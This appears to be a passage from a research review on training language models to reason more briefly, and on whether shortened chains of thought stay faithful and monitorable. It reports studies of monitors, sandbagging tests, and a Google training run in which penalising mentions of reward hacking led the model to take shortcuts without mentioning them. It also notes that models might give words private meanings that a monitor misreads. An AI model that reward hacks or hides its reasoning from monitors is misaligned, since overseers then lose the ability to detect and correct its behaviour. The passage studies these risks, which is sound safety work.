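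Hong and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and the online methods did better when Zhao and colleagues tested them. Zhao and colleagues measured 39.3% for L1, 14 points more than Hong and colleagues had measured for L1-Max at almost the same length. The two groups may have used different trained models or prompts. For TrEff, Zhao and colleagues found a loss of 0.7 points, while Hong and colleagues found a loss of 3.3 points, which is about one problem. Each group's own method also did well in its own tests, so small differences between the groups' results mean little.

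The newer online methods nevertheless appear to outperform LCPO on this exam. On-policy fine-tuning and both versions of DOT cut more tokens, and accuracy either fell less or rose. Part of DOT's gain comes from reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems, which raised accuracy by 2.5 points without any truncation of outliers. LCPO trains on only a few hundred pairs, uses far less computing and is not designed to improve the model's mathematics. Nobody has yet compared LCPO with on-policy fine-tuning or DOT on the same problems with the same amount of computing.

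### Larger models and developers' practice

Developers of large models also use reinforcement learning to control length. According to Wu and colleagues, Kimi k1.5's developers used a reward that compares the lengths of answers within a group. The developers also tried averaging the parameters of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers directly, which shortens reasoning without much further training. DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash with reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

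Evidence for the methods in this section extends to models with 32 billion parameters. At that size, DOT with a limit of 8,000 tokens shortened answers on AIME 2024 from 10,299 to 4,151 tokens, and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.2%. The stricter limit of 4,000 tokens, which had barely affected the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, lowered the larger model's accuracy to 65.3%. SmartThinker also worked on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that Alibaba had already trained extensively, shortening its answers by 41% and raising its average accuracy from 88.5% to 89.0%.

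Wu and colleagues doubt that public data would be enough to improve the strongest open models in this way. Models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 have trained on far more problems than are publicly available, and their answers to the public ones barely vary. Every method that compares a model's answers with each other depends on that variation. A developer with harder, unpublished problems could still use these methods, but academic groups can't easily test whether the savings would be as large.

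## Whether shortened reasoning stays sound and readable

When developers rank two reasoning traces only by length and whether the final answer is correct, the labels don't reflect whether the steps are valid, whether a person could follow them, or whether they show how the model reached its answer. The preferred trace can contain two errors that cancel out, or omit the consideration that decided the answer. This is a problem for anyone who reads traces to check a model's work or catch misbehaviour.

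### The quality of the steps

Pan and colleagues examined the steps that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model wrote on MATH-500, before and after training. Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ) judged each of the steps that GPT-4o had marked out and chose one of four labels:

- A valid step is sound and contributes to the solution.
- A faulty step contains a logical, factual or mathematical error.
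- An invalid reflection tries to check or correct the reasoning but fails, for instance by continuing a flawed argument.
- A redundant step repeats earlier reasoning or adds nothing useful.

The majority decided the label, and people reviewed steps on which the judges strongly disagreed. The token counts below are averages over all answers, correct and wrong:

| Training | Tokens | Faulty steps | Invalid reflections | Redundant steps |
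|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4,621 | 102 | 124 | 132 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,717 | 68 | 86 | 98 |
| DPO on Kimi-style pairs | 4,074 | 84 | 92 | 102 |
| SimPO on DAST pairs | 3,839 | 92 | 104 | 107 |
| ChainPrune | 2,643 | 43 | 47 | 45 |

ChainPrune, which builds its preferred traces by merging several samples, more than halved the number of faulty steps, invalid reflections and redundant steps. However, a shorter trace has fewer opportunities for error, and ChainPrune's answers had 43% fewer tokens than the original model's. Relative to length, faulty steps fell by 26%, invalid reflections by 34% and redundant steps by 40%.

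Supervised fine-tuning shortened the answers almost as much, but they contained 13% more faulty steps and 26% more redundant steps, relative to their length, than the original model's answers. Two models can therefore write equally short answers that differ considerably in quality.

Pan and colleagues don't state how many answers the judges read, but the sample was probably small. The original model averaged 146 steps per answer, counted by blank lines, so 500 answers would contain about 73,000 steps. If only 132 of those were redundant, there would have been little reason to shorten the model's reasoning. In a small sample, a few long answers could account for much of the difference between methods.

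The judging also favours short traces in some ways. All four labels apply to steps that are present, so a trace is not penalised for skipping a necessary step. A check that confirms a correct result adds no new information, so judges may well label it redundant, even though the same habit of checking would catch an error on another problem. In another way, the judging favours long traces, because each judge saw at most three steps on either side of the one it was judging. A calculation that the model repeats 20 steps later can therefore pass as new, and such repeats are more likely in a long trace. DeepSeek also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on R1's traces, so the two models may overlook some of the same flaws.

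### What a reader needs from a trace

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score traces on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The coverage score would reflect missing steps that ChainPrune's judges couldn't detect. A language model scores the traces using a written prompt, which Emmons and colleagues first tested on traces they had deliberately degraded. Traces from several frontier models on hard benchmarks then received high scores. The scores describe a model's ordinary behaviour and don't replace tests on models that try to evade a reader.

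Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, define monitorability as whether a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its trace. They distinguish this from faithfulness, which requires the trace to reflect the model's actual computation. For example, if a model doing long multiplication does not write down that 2 times 2 is 4, its trace is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the multiplication table loses no information. By this standard, shortening a trace is harmful only when it removes information the monitor could not get elsewhere, such as the fact that a hint decided the answer.

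One way to measure monitorability is to plant such a hint. Suppose a model chooses the wrong option A 10% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The hint then caused 40 of those 50 percentage points, or about four fifths of the A answers. A monitor reads the traces and flags those in which the hint seems to have mattered. Its score, g-mean², is in essence the share of influenced answers it catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears, with an adjustment for answers that would have been A anyway. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

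The measurement can produce false alarms. Guan, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent drop in monitorability late in a reinforcement-learning run, in a test of sandbagging (deliberately answering badly). By then the hints had almost stopped affecting the model. Chance differences between samples made it look as if a hint had worked on some problems, and the monitor detected no influence there because there was none.

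The correction uses the first 18 of the 30 samples for each condition to determine whether a problem shows a clear effect, and the other 12 to calculate the score. From about step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, too few to report a result. The same caution applies to any comparison of a model before and after training for brevity, particularly if training has made its answers more variable.

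### Length penalties and faithful explanations

The most direct evidence on brevity comes from *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026). They trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition problems, using reinforcement learning with three kinds of length pressure: ThinkPrune's fixed limit, L1's target length in the prompt, and a penalty based on length relative to other answers to the same problem. They tested L1 at three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and setting in total.

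To measure faithfulness, they had other language models predict the trained model's behaviour. The predictor sees a question, such as whether a patient with certain measurements has diabetes, along with the model's answer. It then predicts the model's answer about a similar patient, once without the trace and once with it:

faithfulness score = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

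If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed a third of the errors and the score is 33%. Across seven tasks, six about predicting outcomes for people and one about moral choices, the score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. The results varied widely:

| Model | Length pressure | Change in trace length | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | L1 | about −70% | 38.4% to about 21% |
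| Qwen3-4B | Group-relative | −75% | 32.7% to 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Group-relative | −65% | 29.8% to 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkPrune | −42% | No reduction |
| Olmo3-7B | ThinkPrune | −29% | No reduction |

The third row shows that a trace can lose most of its length and become slightly more informative. Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the faithfulness losses elsewhere to inconsistent answers. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, nobody can predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy, however good the trace. They sampled ten answers per question to estimate this ceiling. In most of the settings where faithfulness fell, the lower ceiling explained more than half of the loss. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

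On the diabetes task, for example, Olmo3-7B relied on blood glucose before training. It answered yes for every patient in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and glucose was the deciding factor in its traces. After training with L1 at a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic patients, about half for prediabetic ones and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Prediabetic glucose was still the main risk in the traces, but the answers no longer reliably followed it. The faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

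Inconsistency is a less worrying explanation than concealment, but anyone who relied on those traces would still be misled about how the model decides. Shorter reasoning doesn't always cause inconsistency. On a task about bank marketing, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its faithfulness score by around 20 points. In the mathematics experiments of Nohara and colleagues, longer reasoning made the answers vary more. All the models here learned brevity on mathematics and then faced quite different tasks, which may partly explain the uneven results.

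The traces also became less informative in one kind of case, when the second question led the model to change its answer. Readers most need the traces in these cases, to learn what would change the answer. The original traces were already misleading there and lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, although a perfect predictor could have gained 6 to 10 points.

### Whether a monitor still notices outside influence

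Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested it by planting two kinds of influence. In the first, the model helped a user make a decision after a message or document revealed what the user wanted to hear, either in a plain summary or indirectly through material such as emails and browsing history. In the second, a sentence added to a medical question favoured a wrong option, for instance by saying that most colleagues believed it was correct. A monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read only the trace and judged whether the influence had changed the answer.

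The trained models acknowledged these influences about as often as the original ones, except when training had shortened their traces very heavily. The damage depended more on how much a model's traces had shrunk than on their absolute length, so one model could write longer traces than another and still be much harder to monitor.

These results probably differ from the faithfulness results because the two tasks need different amounts of text. Admitting that a colleague's opinion swayed the answer takes one sentence, while explaining a diagnosis well enough to predict the next one takes many. An admission is also easier to find in 350 tokens than in several thousand.

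These results may not carry over to preference training, because all the models were trained with reinforcement learning. The test also covers only influences that the researchers thought to plant, and nothing in training had encouraged the models to hide them.

### Penalties on what a trace contains

Penalising the mention of something during training gives a model an incentive to hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, also acted on the model's written reasoning. The penalty depended on the content of the reasoning, not its length.

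Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459 for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start.

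In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence is one small run and one comparison. OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct optimisation of its models' traces. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists which training pressures make traces harder to monitor as an open question.

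Preference pairs fall somewhere between the two kinds of pressure. The pairs are labeled by length, but training on them makes any text typical of the rejected traces less likely. Suppose a model mentions a user's stated opinion in 50% of its longest traces and 20% of its shortest. Training on those pairs would discourage the mention, even if nobody intended that. Developers could check for this by counting such statements in the preferred and rejected traces before training. ConCISE shapes the text more directly, by inserting phrases of certainty into its preferred traces. A model that learns from them may sound sure of steps it would otherwise have questioned, so readers would lose a useful warning.

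### Repetition and verification

A trace that states the same result four times is tedious to check, and a reader can easily miss a contradiction among the repeats. Removing the repeats helps the reader, but removing verification is riskier, and verification is hard to tell apart from repetition because a successful check arrives at the same result again.

Suppose a model's first answer is wrong on 10 of 100 problems. When it checks its work, it corrects four of these answers and expresses unresolved doubt about two of the other six. Without the checks, all 100 traces would look cleaner, but ten answers would be wrong instead of six, and the model would express no doubt about any of the ten.

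*Correct, Concise and Complete* penalises only the tokens after the first correct answer, because cutting individual words or sentences can disrupt the flow of the reasoning. This preserves the reasoning that leads to the answer but penalises any checks that follow it. A trace that never reaches the right answer gets no penalty, but a model trained this way may still stop at a wrong first answer, as with Chen and colleagues' first-correct rule.

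Developers could instead choose, among correct traces of similar length, the one with the best coverage. That would again put pressure on content, and a model might learn to write traces that satisfy the judge without reflecting how it reaches its answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a safeguard against a related danger, that a model could give familiar wording a new, private meaning that a monitor would misread. The method trains mainly on the least informative traces, to make them more useful to a monitor. A second term in the loss discourages private meanings by limiting how far the outputs that follow a given trace can change.
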